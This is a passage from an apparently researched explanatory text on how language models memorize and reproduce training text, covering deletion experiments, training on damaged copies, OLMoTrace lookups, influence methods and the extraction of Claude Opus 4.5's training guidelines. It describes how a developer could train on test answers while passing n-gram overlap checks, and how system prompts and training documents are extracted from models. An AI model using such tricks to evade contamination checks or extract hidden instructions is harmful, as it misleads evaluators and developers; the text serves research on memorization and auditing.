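The original OLMo, which was trained without the deletion, completed fewer of the 1,000 passages at other checkpoints than at the one the researchers had used to choose them. Even a model trained on all the text therefore tends to score below 100% on such a list, so the 74.4% makes the deletion look more effective than it was. Bordt and Pawelczyk didn't try stricter filters, so their result supports the finding about exact deletion but is not evidence for or against the 1%.

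### Training on damaged copies

Liu and colleagues tested whether someone could teach a model a text by manufacturing near-copies of it. They used a newspaper excerpt about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and a Google blog post about its Willow quantum chip. Each was about 1,000 characters long and was either too recent to be in the models' original training data or very unlikely to be in it. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text and used them to fine-tune Gemma and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters.

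One method kept a single fragment of the text in each copy and filled the rest with random tokens. The fragments varied between copies and overlapped, and the model would have to join them. The method mostly failed with 25-token fragments, and only some models succeeded with 100-token fragments.

Another method replaced tokens at random throughout the text. Even the smallest model completed the original exactly when half the tokens were replaced. In 1,000 such copies, the original token appears at any given position about 500 times, while the remaining copies have random tokens there that rarely match. Training therefore pushes the model towards the original token, because it recurs most often.

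The researchers also flipped capitals at random, as in "THIS Is A stRing", which changes the tokens but not the letters. This generally worked too, and larger models succeeded more often.

Whether the damaged copies "contain" the text depends on n. If each token has an even chance of surviving, 1,000 copies of a 250-token text should include about 235 intact ten-token stretches, counting overlapping ones. The chance that they include even one intact 50-token stretch is less than one in a billion. Replacing tokens at regular intervals instead guarantees that no overlap is longer than the gap between replacements. A dishonest developer could therefore train a model on the answers to a test and truthfully report that the training data shared no 8-token run with them.

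### What the critics dispute

Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram overlap fails to capture what people mean by training on a text, whatever the value of n. They think the definition's flaw is that it leaves out other information that reaches the model through the design of the training data, not that it measures similarity badly. For example, nobody could have made the damaged copies of the Willow post without having the whole post.

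Researchers who develop methods for making a trained model forget something, called "unlearning", usually treat a model retrained without the text as the ideal result. The experiment shows that even such a model may still produce the text.

In July 2026 Cooper and colleagues, whose matched comparisons set the thresholds for Llama's books, replied that such completions are not a counterexample to extraction. They count a text as a member of the training data if any training sequence lies within a chosen distance of it, such as a few token edits. By that standard the Sixth Amendment was never removed, and a model that completes it shows memorization. They add that the conclusion would be too strong even if no close copies remained, because a valid extraction claim always compares a passage with unseen controls under the same procedure. A times table would fail that comparison because the model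 would score about as high on tables it had never seen.

The reply is right about the natural survivors, but it partly argues against a position that Liu and colleagues didn't take. They printed the near-copies themselves, described many of the survivors as de facto members, and reported that completion and membership usually coincide. Percy Liang of Stanford co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the two positions are closer than they sound.

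They still differ on damaged copies. If half the tokens in a 50-token passage are random, the copy is about 25 edits from the original. Cooper and colleagues allowed five in their near-verbatim measurements on books. Under that limit the Willow post counts as unseen, yet the fine-tuned model gives it a very high probability, so anyone comparing it with ordinary unseen posts would classify it as memorized. Most people would agree, and would say the definition of membership is at fault.

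Raising the tolerance to 25 edits would include the post again, along with many texts that merely share a template. Cooper and colleagues require the researcher to choose the tolerance in advance. Liu and colleagues doubt that any measure of distance between two texts is enough. The false-positive guarantee doesn't solve this problem either, because it assumes that the text under test resembles the controls, which isn't true of a text that someone has planted in disguise.

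The disagreement matters less for a single quotation. A long, distinctive completion is good evidence that the model learned from some version of the words, but it doesn't show which document they came from. If a model recites a newspaper's article, the recitation alone doesn't show whether the developer trained on the newspaper's own copy or only on copies from other sites.

### Recited, reconstructed or recollected

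That a model still completes some sentences after their removal suggests that exact completions have several causes. Prashanth and colleagues had already proposed three categories, based on 64-token passages that Pythia models complete exactly when given the first 32 tokens. They class a completion as recitation if the passage has at least six duplicates in the training data, and as reconstruction if it repeats a short sequence or counts upward. They class everything else as recollection, meaning that the model apparently learned the text from only a few exposures.

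Recitation accounted for most of the completed passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% in the model with 70 million parameters to 11.34% in the one with 12 billion. Larger models therefore seem to be better at learning a rare text.

But many of the recollected passages in ordinary language are legal or religious texts, which should be common on the web. Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that small differences in translation or section numbering make each version count as rare. If so, the explanation for these passages is much the same as for the Sixth Amendment.

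*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* supports this suspicion. The paper examines passages that Pythia 6.9B could recite although they seemed rare in its training data. It classifies 54% as templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% as variants of other texts, 17% as counting or repeating sequences, and 8% as combinations of frequent patterns. The paper also tests what the model could recite after training on new texts exactly once. In the best case, it could recite only about 12 tokens of a text on average, and fewer when each training step included more unrelated text, as Pythia's original training did.

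In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested whether the three categories correspond to anything inside the model. They treated the attention weights of Pythia models as images and trained image-recognition networks to sort the passages by category. They judged each set of categories by the F1 score of its worst category. This score combines the share of that category's passages that the network finds with the share of passages it assigns to the category that belong there.

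The scheme that sorts text into recitation, reconstruction, recollection and non-memorized text scored lowest on recollection, at 64.7%. The best of the 54 schemes the researchers tried had only three categories and scored at least 89.0% on each. Its categories are non-memorized, guessed and recalled text. In guessed text, the prefix largely determines the suffix, and recalled text is everything else the model completes. The scheme doesn't use the number of copies in the training data. Three categories are easier to sort than four, but this scheme still scored best after the researchers adjusted for that.

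This is good evidence against treating recollection as a separate process, but weaker evidence for the exact scheme proposed to replace it. A scheme that kept the original, narrower definition of reconstruction and merged the other two categories scored 87.7%. The networks also took only attention weights as input, and much of a model's recall seems to happen in the feed-forward layers. Repetitive text leaves diagonal stripes in the attention weights, so the networks may partly have learned to detect repetition.

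### Swapping parts between two models

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization*, a Stanford study, compared two versions of a small Pythia model whose continued training differed only in whether the data included a set of new texts. The version trained without the texts still predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other had memorized. The share is probably higher for ordinary prose and larger models, because some of the texts were randomly shuffled, which made them harder to predict, and the model had only 160 million parameters.

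For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied activations from the model that had memorized the texts into the one that hadn't, while both processed the same opening. This could make the second model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four.

They then measured how much of the work the untrained model's own components could do. For each component, p_out is the success rate when they transplanted its output, and p_in is the rate when they transplanted only its input and let the untrained component process it. p_none is the rate when they transplanted neither. The share of the effect that the untrained component can reproduce is

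R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If these rates were, hypothetically, 60%, 40% and 10%, R would be (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 60%. In most layers R was above 50%, so components never trained on the text could produce more than half of the gain over the third rate once they received the right input. In a few early layers R was about 30%, which makes those layers more likely to store the text.

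This overlap helps explain why it is hard to remove a memorized text from a trained model. The researchers tested unlearning methods on GPT-Neo 125M, another small open model. After two of the methods, slightly altering the prompts raised the share of passages the model recited in full from 22% to 56%. A third method, which switches off selected neurons, resisted altered prompts better but often left the model repeating itself.

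Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) report results in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* that seem at first to contradict this. They searched the same GPT-Neo model for circuits, small sets of connections that account for a particular behavior. Circuits with at most 5% of the connections reproduced at least 85% of the full model's performance at starting a memorized continuation or staying on one. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but some circuits could only continue one. Circuits found on Wikipedia passages also blocked memorized text in code, emails and web pages, but were less reliable at triggering it there.

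The two findings are compatible because each circuit test concerns the choice of one token, such as whether "who" or a full stop follows "South Korean fencer". A few connections can determine that choice, but reciting a whole passage takes many such choices. The printed examples are also formulaic biographies of athletes, so these circuits may be less informative about distinctive prose.

A model can produce individual tokens of a memorized sentence by ordinary prediction, but memorization may still make the whole sentence far more probable. Suppose two models, only one of which trained on a 20-token quotation, each give 15 of its tokens a probability of 0.9. The model that trained on it also gives each of the other five 0.9, while the model that didn't gives each of them 0.01. The trained model then produces the quotation about 12% of the time, and the other about twice in 100 billion attempts.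 Those five tokens account for the entire difference, a factor of about six billion.

The result depends on the comparison model's training data. If only exact copies of the Sixth Amendment were deleted, the model would still learn the words from near-copies, and its completion would look like ordinary prediction. To show that the amendment was memorized, researchers would need a comparison model trained without any version of it.

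## Tracing OLMo's words to its published training data

Looking up a sentence in a model's published training data takes seconds and doesn't require retraining the model without that sentence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the training data for its OLMo models. The data for OLMo 2 32B, the model in the Wikipedia experiment, contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

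When a model's training corpus is public, researchers can check directly whether it contains a sentence instead of having to infer it. They can also count the copies, read the documents that contain them, and confirm that a control sentence is absent. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of search available to ordinary users. On Ai2's chat site, the tool highlights parts of an OLMo answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool traced to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

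### How the search works

Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the software sorts the corpus in advance. It builds a suffix array, where "suffix" means all the text from some position to the end of the corpus. The array lists the positions in the dictionary order of the text that starts there. For a corpus that consists only of "to be or not to be", it looks like this:

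| Position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

Both occurrences of "to be" are now next to each other. To find them, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

OLMoTrace splits an answer into tokens and finds, for each position, the longest stretch of the answer that starts there and occurs in the corpus. This takes only one search per position, because the software can look up the whole rest of the answer. If that text isn't in the corpus, the longest match is with one of the two neighbors of the spot where it would go. In the small example, "to be happy" would go between positions 5 and 1, and it shares "to be" with both. The software drops matches that lie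 inside longer ones. It also doesn't let a match continue past a full stop or line break, so a two-sentence quotation shows up as two matches at best.

Most of the matches are ordinary phrases, and OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest. It multiplies the frequencies of a match's tokens in the training data and prefers the matches with the lowest products. Six tokens that each have a frequency of one in 100 give 10⁻¹², while three that each have a frequency of one in a million give 10⁻¹⁸, so the shorter match ranks first. OLMoTrace keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the answer, rounded up, which makes 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' test. The developers originally ranked matches by length. When they switched to token frequency, the share of top-ranked documents that an AI judge considered relevant rose from 57% to 64%.

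The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, picking them at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches into a single highlight. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the answer together as the query. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

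### What a match proves

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the document displayed. Bilbo Baggins shouts "I'm going on an adventure!" in Peter Jackson's 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction was very likely quoting the film, and OLMo could have learned the line from any page that quoted it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

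A match also doesn't rule out retrieval. OLMoTrace searches the training data for wording from the finished answer and uses the prompt only to rank documents. If the user had pasted in the film's script, the highlight would have looked the same.

Unhighlighted words may also be in the corpus, because the tool discards most of the matches it finds. Even a direct search can miss a copy that differs only in a quotation mark or a line break.

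The highlights can also mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows how a short biography of the singer Celine Dion breaks into matches such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", which may each come from a different page. When two such matches overlap, merging them can produce a sentence that is nowhere in the corpus. Suppose one page contains "the minister said the plan would cut thousands of jobs", and another, by a trade union, contains "would cut thousands of jobs in the north within a year". If the model writes "the minister said the plan would cut thousands of jobs in the north within a year", OLMoTrace highlights the whole sentence without a break because both matches are genuine, even though the minister never mentioned the north.

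*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) presents SimpleTrace, a version of the tool that avoids this problem. SimpleTrace merges two matches only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus, and it can trace a quotation that continues past a full stop. On the 52-terabyte index of OLMo 3's pre-training data, it traced 64 passages in 7.4 seconds, while the researchers' reconstruction of OLMoTrace took 141 seconds.

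### When one word changes

A more basic weakness of exact search is that a single changed word splits a match in two. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured the effect on computer code, where a model may keep a program's structure but rename its variables. They took fragments from programs, replaced some recurring words with random strings, and tested whether each tool could find the original program among 100,000.

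A tool scored 1 for putting the right program first, 1/2 for putting it second, and so on, with 0 if it was missing. On 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace averaged 44.3% of the maximum and the researchers' own method averaged 89.6%. Their method picks out 100 similar programs with a neural network, then compares many short, overlapping pieces of text, most of which stay the same when a name is changed. On 7-token fragments OLMoTrace scored higher, averaging 26.1% against 10.5%, because such short fragments rarely contain a renamed word.

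The comparison somewhat favors the new method, whose scores seem to come from a test in which only half the fragments had renamed words. But that can't explain a gap of 45 points, because the method's average score fell by only four points when the researchers raised the chance of replacing a word from 10% to 60%.

Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's statement would also break up into short matches. The longest match with the original, "of up to £8,000", must occur in many articles about pay, so the search probably wouldn't lead to the right one.

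Newer tools also find inexact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches trillion-token corpora while allowing for replaced, added and missing words. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) loosen the match further in *InfiniSearch*, which has a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma", and searches for combinations of them. They tried it on a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens. On a smaller test collection, the first stage of a typical search took 33 seconds, compared with less than half a second for BM25. InfiniSearch can find a document on the same subject that shares no phrase with the answer, but a looser match is weaker evidence that the model learned its wording there.

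### How often ordinary answers overlap with existing text

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots 3,696 ordinary requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda, whereas most extraction studies try to make a model recite its training data. They didn't have the models' training data, so they searched for the chatbots' output in 10 terabytes of web text. They counted every exact match of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight to ten words, except text the prompt had supplied.

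Depending on the model, such runs made up about 7% to 15% of the text. The rate was over 27% for encyclopedia articles and much lower for fiction. Only about 2.5% of the answers contained a run of 100 characters.

The researchers made the same measurement on stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online. The median was zero for all three, so at least half the texts of each kind contained no 50-character run. The average for film reviews was still above 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, 101 copied older reviews on the same site, IMDb, and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

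This comparison doesn't show how much of the models' overlap is memorization, because while some of the runs were distinctive, others were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", and a model may write more conventionally than a person. In news articles the models wrote, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the end of a model's training as for later ones, which suggests that memorization accounts for a substantial part of it. Some of the reproduced passages were quotations from interviews and films, and the models sometimes attributed them to the wrong person or to nobody. The main tests used models from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

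Barmina and colleagues used three models whose developers had published the training data, including OLMo 3 32B, so they could search that data directly. They generated 200,000 texts of up to 256 tokens each. Some prompts were everyday sentences that volunteers had written for a language-learning collection, and others were sentences from unseen sources that resembled the training data. The researchers removed any sentence that occurred in the training data. For OLMo 3, this eliminated 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences, which shows that finding a short, ordinary sentence in a corpus of this size means little.

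For comparison, they also gave the models the first 50 tokens of real training documents, a single common word, or no prompt at all. They then counted the outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data:

| What the model received | Outputs with a 50-token match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
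| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% comes from OLMo 3. Of the 100 matching outputs the researchers inspected from it, 72 were code or programming exercises. The figure is weak evidence about chatbots, because people don't normally send them empty prompts and all three models tested were base models, which developers haven't yet trained to hold a conversation. But it shows that a model can recite long passages even when nobody is trying to extract them.

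The third row of the table also shows how hard it is to connect a match with a particular document. The models continued the prompt with the source document's true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents, and many of the passages occurred dozens of times in the corpus.

### Estimating what a document contributed

Influence methods estimate how a model's output would differ if a document had been absent from the training data, without retraining the model. They aim to provide the causal information that lookup leaves out. Context attribution makes a similar estimate for parts of a prompt.

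Let L(q) be the model's loss on a quotation q, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model generates q, and let L(z) be its loss on a training document z. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast L(z) changes as each of the model's weights increases. Ideally, training ends at weights where the gradients of all n documents sum to zero. Without z, the sum would no longer be zero there, and training would end at slightly different weights. How different depends on how sharply the average loss curves, which the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, describes.

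To a first approximation, the weights move by H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying this by the gradient for the quotation gives the change in the quotation's loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so the influence score leaves it out:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A high score means the quotation would have been less probable without the document. For example, we can ignore H and consider a model with only two weights. If the quotation's gradient is (3, 1), a document with the gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and one with the gradient (−1, 3) scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0.

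Training rarely ends at a point where the gradients sum to zero, so the formula is an approximation even in theory. It also estimates the effect of removing only one document at a time. If the model learned a line from fifty pages that all contain it, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

The computation is enormous, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this for a model with 8 billion weights by compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Storing the compressed gradients for all 365 million training passages took 87 terabytes. The passages contained 160 billion tokens, less than 4% of the number in OLMo 2's training data.

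For each of about 5,400 facts, the researchers looked at the ten highest-ranked passages. BM25, which doesn't use the model, found a passage stating the fact in 84.5% of cases, and the influence method did so in 51.5%. When a prompt asked which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, the passage with the most influence on the answer "Germany" was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

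Chang and colleagues argue that such passages can influence the model more than a passage that states the fact. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. Passages chosen by the influence method raised it more than 2.5 times as much as those chosen by BM25. The test is not fully independent of the method, because the method selects passages whose gradients resemble the answer's, and a training step moves the weights along those gradients. The test also measures what a passage adds at the end of training, which may differ from what the model would have lost if it had never trained on that passage.

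In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, and kept the facts that only the models trained with those sentences had learned. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. This may be partly an artifact, because the way the researchers scaled the influence scores favored very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

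Both studies traced facts, which a model can piece together from many partial sources. An exact quotation depends more on particular wording, so the documents that most influence it may be more likely to contain it, but neither study tested this. It is also hard to know which documents should rank highest for a real fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by teaching models fictitious facts, which they can learn only from the documents that state them.

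The newest methods are faster but still don't cover a corpus as large as OLMo 2's. *STRIDE* (2026) estimated the influence of all the pre-training data on a model with 1.38 billion parameters in 9.9 hours, but that data had only 18.2 billion tokens. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies its method to OLMo 2 32B, but only to the example conversations from its later training, not to the trillions of tokens before them. Checking the estimates by retraining takes a lot of computation even for small models. It took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

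### Famous sentences and the number of copies

The index behind OLMoTrace can also count copies of a passage. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used these counts to test the common assumption that a sentence is easy for a model to predict because it was in the training data. Nik Khah took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and looked up how often each appeared in OLMo 2's pre-training data. Most of the comparison sentences, chosen to be absent from that data, were the same kind of sentence with one word changed, such as "cottage" for "house". The index confirmed that none of these altered sentences occurred in the data.

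OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in the study, separated members from non-members with an AUC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC fell as the number of copies rose, from 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999.

The AUC was 0.83 for twelve famous lines from sources such as *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address. These lines had a median of about 1,200 copies, so the model may have memorized them. But famous lines could also be easier to predict for other reasons, such as the many texts that imitate them.

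To separate the two explanations, Nik Khah compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, whose training data is also public. If one model's data contains many more copies of a sentence than the other's, that model should predict that sentence better. Because both models are tested on the same sentence, its style and general difficulty largely cancel out. For the ordinary sentences, the difference in copies explained less than 1% of the variation within each book in how the two models' losses differed. The comparison didn't work for the famous lines, because they were common in both collections and always more common in OLMo 2's. Exposure was therefore detectable only in the famous lines, where its effect couldn't be separated from the effect of fame.

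When Nik Khah compared the same twelve famous lines with newly written modern sentences instead of one-word edits, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94. With so few lines, the difference could be chance, but it would also appear if the model were partly recognizing older literary English.

One-word edits are not ideal controls either. The models gave the author's sentence a higher probability than its edit in more than 90% of pairs, making each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. In the 1B and 7B models, the difference was about as large for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. It apparently came from the models' general knowledge that "quite a week" is better English than "rather a week", rather than from memory of Jane Austen's sentence. Anyone who tests a quotation by changing a word and comparing the probabilities could mistake this difference for a sign of memorization.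 The edited version may also be in the corpus, as two of the twelve edited famous lines were, because people had quoted them that way.

Some of the study's results point towards memory. The preference for the original famous lines over their edited versions, measured as the difference in loss per token, grew from 0.55 in the 1B model to 0.93 in the 13B model. It grew less for the ordinary sentences. The lines were equally famous in every test, so fame alone doesn't explain the increase. Memorization could, since larger models are known to memorize more. Twelve lines are too few to settle the question. A better experiment would add new sentences to the training data in controlled numbers of copies, because new sentences wouldn't already be famous.

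## Claude Opus 4.5 recites the guidelines it was trained on

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training data, so outsiders can't search it for the model's words, as they can with OLMo's training data. On the day Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, Richard Weiss, who experiments with language models, asked it for its system prompt, the instructions a developer puts in the context window before a conversation starts. Some answers included a section called "soul_overview", about Claude's character and values. Weiss eventually obtained a document of about 14,000 tokens, as Willison reported in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025).

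The model could have copied this document from the system prompt, recited it from training or made it up. Weiss had neither the training data nor the weights, so he couldn't calculate generation probabilities. He was used to models making up sections of their system prompts, so he had good reason to suspect that this document was made up too. He therefore regenerated the answer ten times and saw only one difference, a missing remark in parentheses. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* slightly overstates this result by describing the ten versions as exactly the same, and adds that Reddit users obtained snippets with identical wording.

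### Why agreement is evidence

When a model makes up prose, it usually has several reasonable ways to continue, and one different word can send the rest of the answer in another direction. Suppose the model's preferred token has an average probability of q. The chance that k separate answers all follow the preferred tokens for n tokens is then

q^(kn)

If q is 0.99, ten answers of 1,000 tokens will almost never agree completely. For an even chance of complete agreement, q has to be about 0.99993, or about 0.999995 if the answers are 14,000 tokens long. Weiss seems to have regenerated the text ten times before he looked for the full document, so 0.99993 may be closer to his case, but even that is very high for invented prose.

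The calculation also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the software replaces each token's probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. If the preferred token has a probability of 0.99 at each step and its only rival has 0.01, lowering T to 0.5 raises the first probability to 0.9801/(0.9801 + 0.0001), or about 0.9999. The chance that ten 1,000-token answers are identical then rises from almost zero to 36%. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the answers should all be identical even if the model is making everything up.

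Willison doesn't give the temperature Weiss used. The missing remark is only weak evidence of randomness, because rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer slightly even at temperature 0.

Agreement can also be misleading when earlier output is still in the context window, because the model may copy it. Regenerating an answer normally discards the old one, so Weiss's ten versions were probably not copies of one another. But they all followed the same earlier messages, so if those messages already contained part of the document, the model could have copied that part every time.

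The Reddit snippets are better evidence on both points, although they cover less text. Other people probably worded their requests differently, and their conversations didn't include Weiss's earlier messages unless someone pasted them in. At low temperature, the model will repeat an invented text if it receives exactly the same input, but a different input will usually change the text. An even stronger test would be to ask the model, at the same settings, for a guideline with a made-up title. If those answers varied while the "soul overview" stayed the same, low randomness couldn't explain the agreement.

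Weiss also noted that the section "sounded rather specific". Specificity is weak evidence by itself, since the Kara Swisher passage in Rosenbaum's book was specific too.

None of this shows whether the text came from a system prompt or was memorized, because a model can repeat either faithfully. The document's length helps distinguish the two. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and judging from a comparison in Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the one for Opus 4.5 has fewer than about 3,500 tokens. The document was about four times that length.

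However, a product can put more into the context window than the published prompt. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of leaked system prompts, mentions two copies of the prompt for the later Opus 4.6. One has 102,000 characters, and the other has 237,000 because it includes descriptions of the model's tools. The published prompt therefore makes copying unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A cleaner check is to use the model through Anthropic's API, where users can leave the system prompt empty.

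### Inventions that repeat

Models often give the same short made-up answer when asked a question again. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) tested four small models on factual questions, asking each question three times. One model answered all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, but the correct answer is football. When a model got a question wrong every time, at least two of its answers were much the same in 16% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

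*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that a model repeated in all 15 random samples. A detector based on agreement distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. For other errors, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92. Part of this gap results from the study's design, because the researchers selected the first group for its consistency. But they also found that the repeated errors didn't become rarer in larger models, although other errors did.

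Newer models' answers can also be more consistent than accurate. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Terra generally agreed more with one another than with the correct answers.

These studies tested short answers. A model can easily answer "baseball" three times because there are few sports to choose from, while a document of several thousand words gives it thousands of chances to vary. Tan and colleagues suggest checking answers with a second model, because different models rarely share a consistent error. That works for trivia but not for a private document, which another company's model shouldn't be able to reproduce even if the document is real.

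A model can also give a consistent but false description of itself. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 41 commercial models' descriptions of their own instructions. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one. The researchers think these models had learned from the output of other companies' models. If so, the consistent answers do come from the weights, but they describe a different model. Zheng and colleagues warn that their consistency score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy".

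### Telling real system prompts from invented ones

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used agreement between answers to estimate whether an extracted prompt is real. They gave 11 models prompts that the researchers knew, then tried to extract them with many differently worded requests, resetting the service each time so that no answer could copy an earlier one. They trained a small language model on 16,000 of the answers to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained by comparing it with the other answers. For most of the models, when the estimate was above 90%, the extraction had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

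The task was easier than Weiss's because there was always a real prompt to find. The researchers' best guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in 68% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, before they discarded any guesses with low estimates. The prompts were also in the context window, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for memorized training text.

Agreement between extractions also doesn't show that the text is complete. Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and got the same text each time. It lacked three sentences that were in an already public version and had one extra. They suggest that Anthropic had updated the prompt, which is plausible, but a model that always skipped the same three sentences would also have produced matching extractions.

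People who collect leaked system prompts use a rougher version of this method. They told Lin and colleagues that they repeat an extraction in independent sessions and check whether the result is plausible for the product. The researchers then compared 88 prompts across six collections. Fifty appeared in more than one collection, and for 22 of those the best match overlapped by more than 70%.

Lin and colleagues treat high overlap as confirmation that a prompt is real, and attribute low overlap to updates and to differences in what the collectors recorded. Those explanations may well be right, but if low overlap never counts against a prompt, the comparison can't identify a fake prompt. High overlap isn't conclusive either, because the same model may have given both collectors the same made-up prompt, or one collector may have copied the other.

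A real text in the context window can also be a decoy. TechBriefly (2025) reported on a supposed GPT-5 system prompt that circulated in August 2025. Users of the forum Hacker News questioned whether it was genuine and reproducible, and suggested that it might be a decoy. Their doubts don't show that the model invented it. If OpenAI had planted a decoy, the model could reproduce it identically every time. The matching outputs would show that the text existed, but not that it was the real system prompt.

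### Anthropic's confirmation and the published text

In early December 2025 Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that Weiss's text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". She said the training included supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Willison had seen the story earlier but waited for confirmation before reporting it.

Askell added that such extractions "aren't always completely accurate", though most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Her comments confirm that the document exists, but not that every sentence in Weiss's copy is in it. Anthropic's staff called the document the "soul doc", and Askell said that Claude had clearly picked up on the name, so the heading "soul_overview" may not have been in the original.

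On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published a later version of more than 35,000 tokens, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Some of its wording is close to the extracted phrases that Willison, Gizmodo and Tangermann, in *Anthropic’s “Soul Overview” for Claude Has Leaked*, had quoted:

| Extracted text, 2025 | Published text, 2026 |
|---|---|
| "occupies a peculiar position in the AI landscape" | The same |
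| "most transformative and potentially dangerous technologies" | "most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies" |
| "This isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet" | "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's a calculated bet" |
| "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |
| "can do for both Anthropic and for the world" | "can do both for Anthropic and for the world" |

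Just after "calculated bet", the two texts also share 28 consecutive words, beginning with "if powerful AI is coming regardless". A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and Weiss had his copy almost two months before Anthropic published the constitution.

The differences are harder to explain because Anthropic was still revising the document. Someone at Anthropic probably replaced "cognitive dissonance" with "contradiction". But "for both Anthropic and for the world" is slightly ungrammatical, so either an editor corrected it or the model had swapped two words. Only the draft used in training could show which. Until Anthropic publishes that draft, anyone who quotes Weiss's copy should say that the wording comes from the model.

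Anthropic's training methods may help explain why the model could recite so much. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. If Anthropic used the earlier document the same way, the model may have trained on many of its sentences repeatedly, which would make verbatim recall more likely.

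### What outsiders can learn about a developer's training

Weiss used only the model's output to recover a training document that Anthropic hadn't published. But the public could be sure of this only because Askell confirmed it. If Anthropic had denied it or said nothing, more regenerations would not have shown whether the text came from a real training document.

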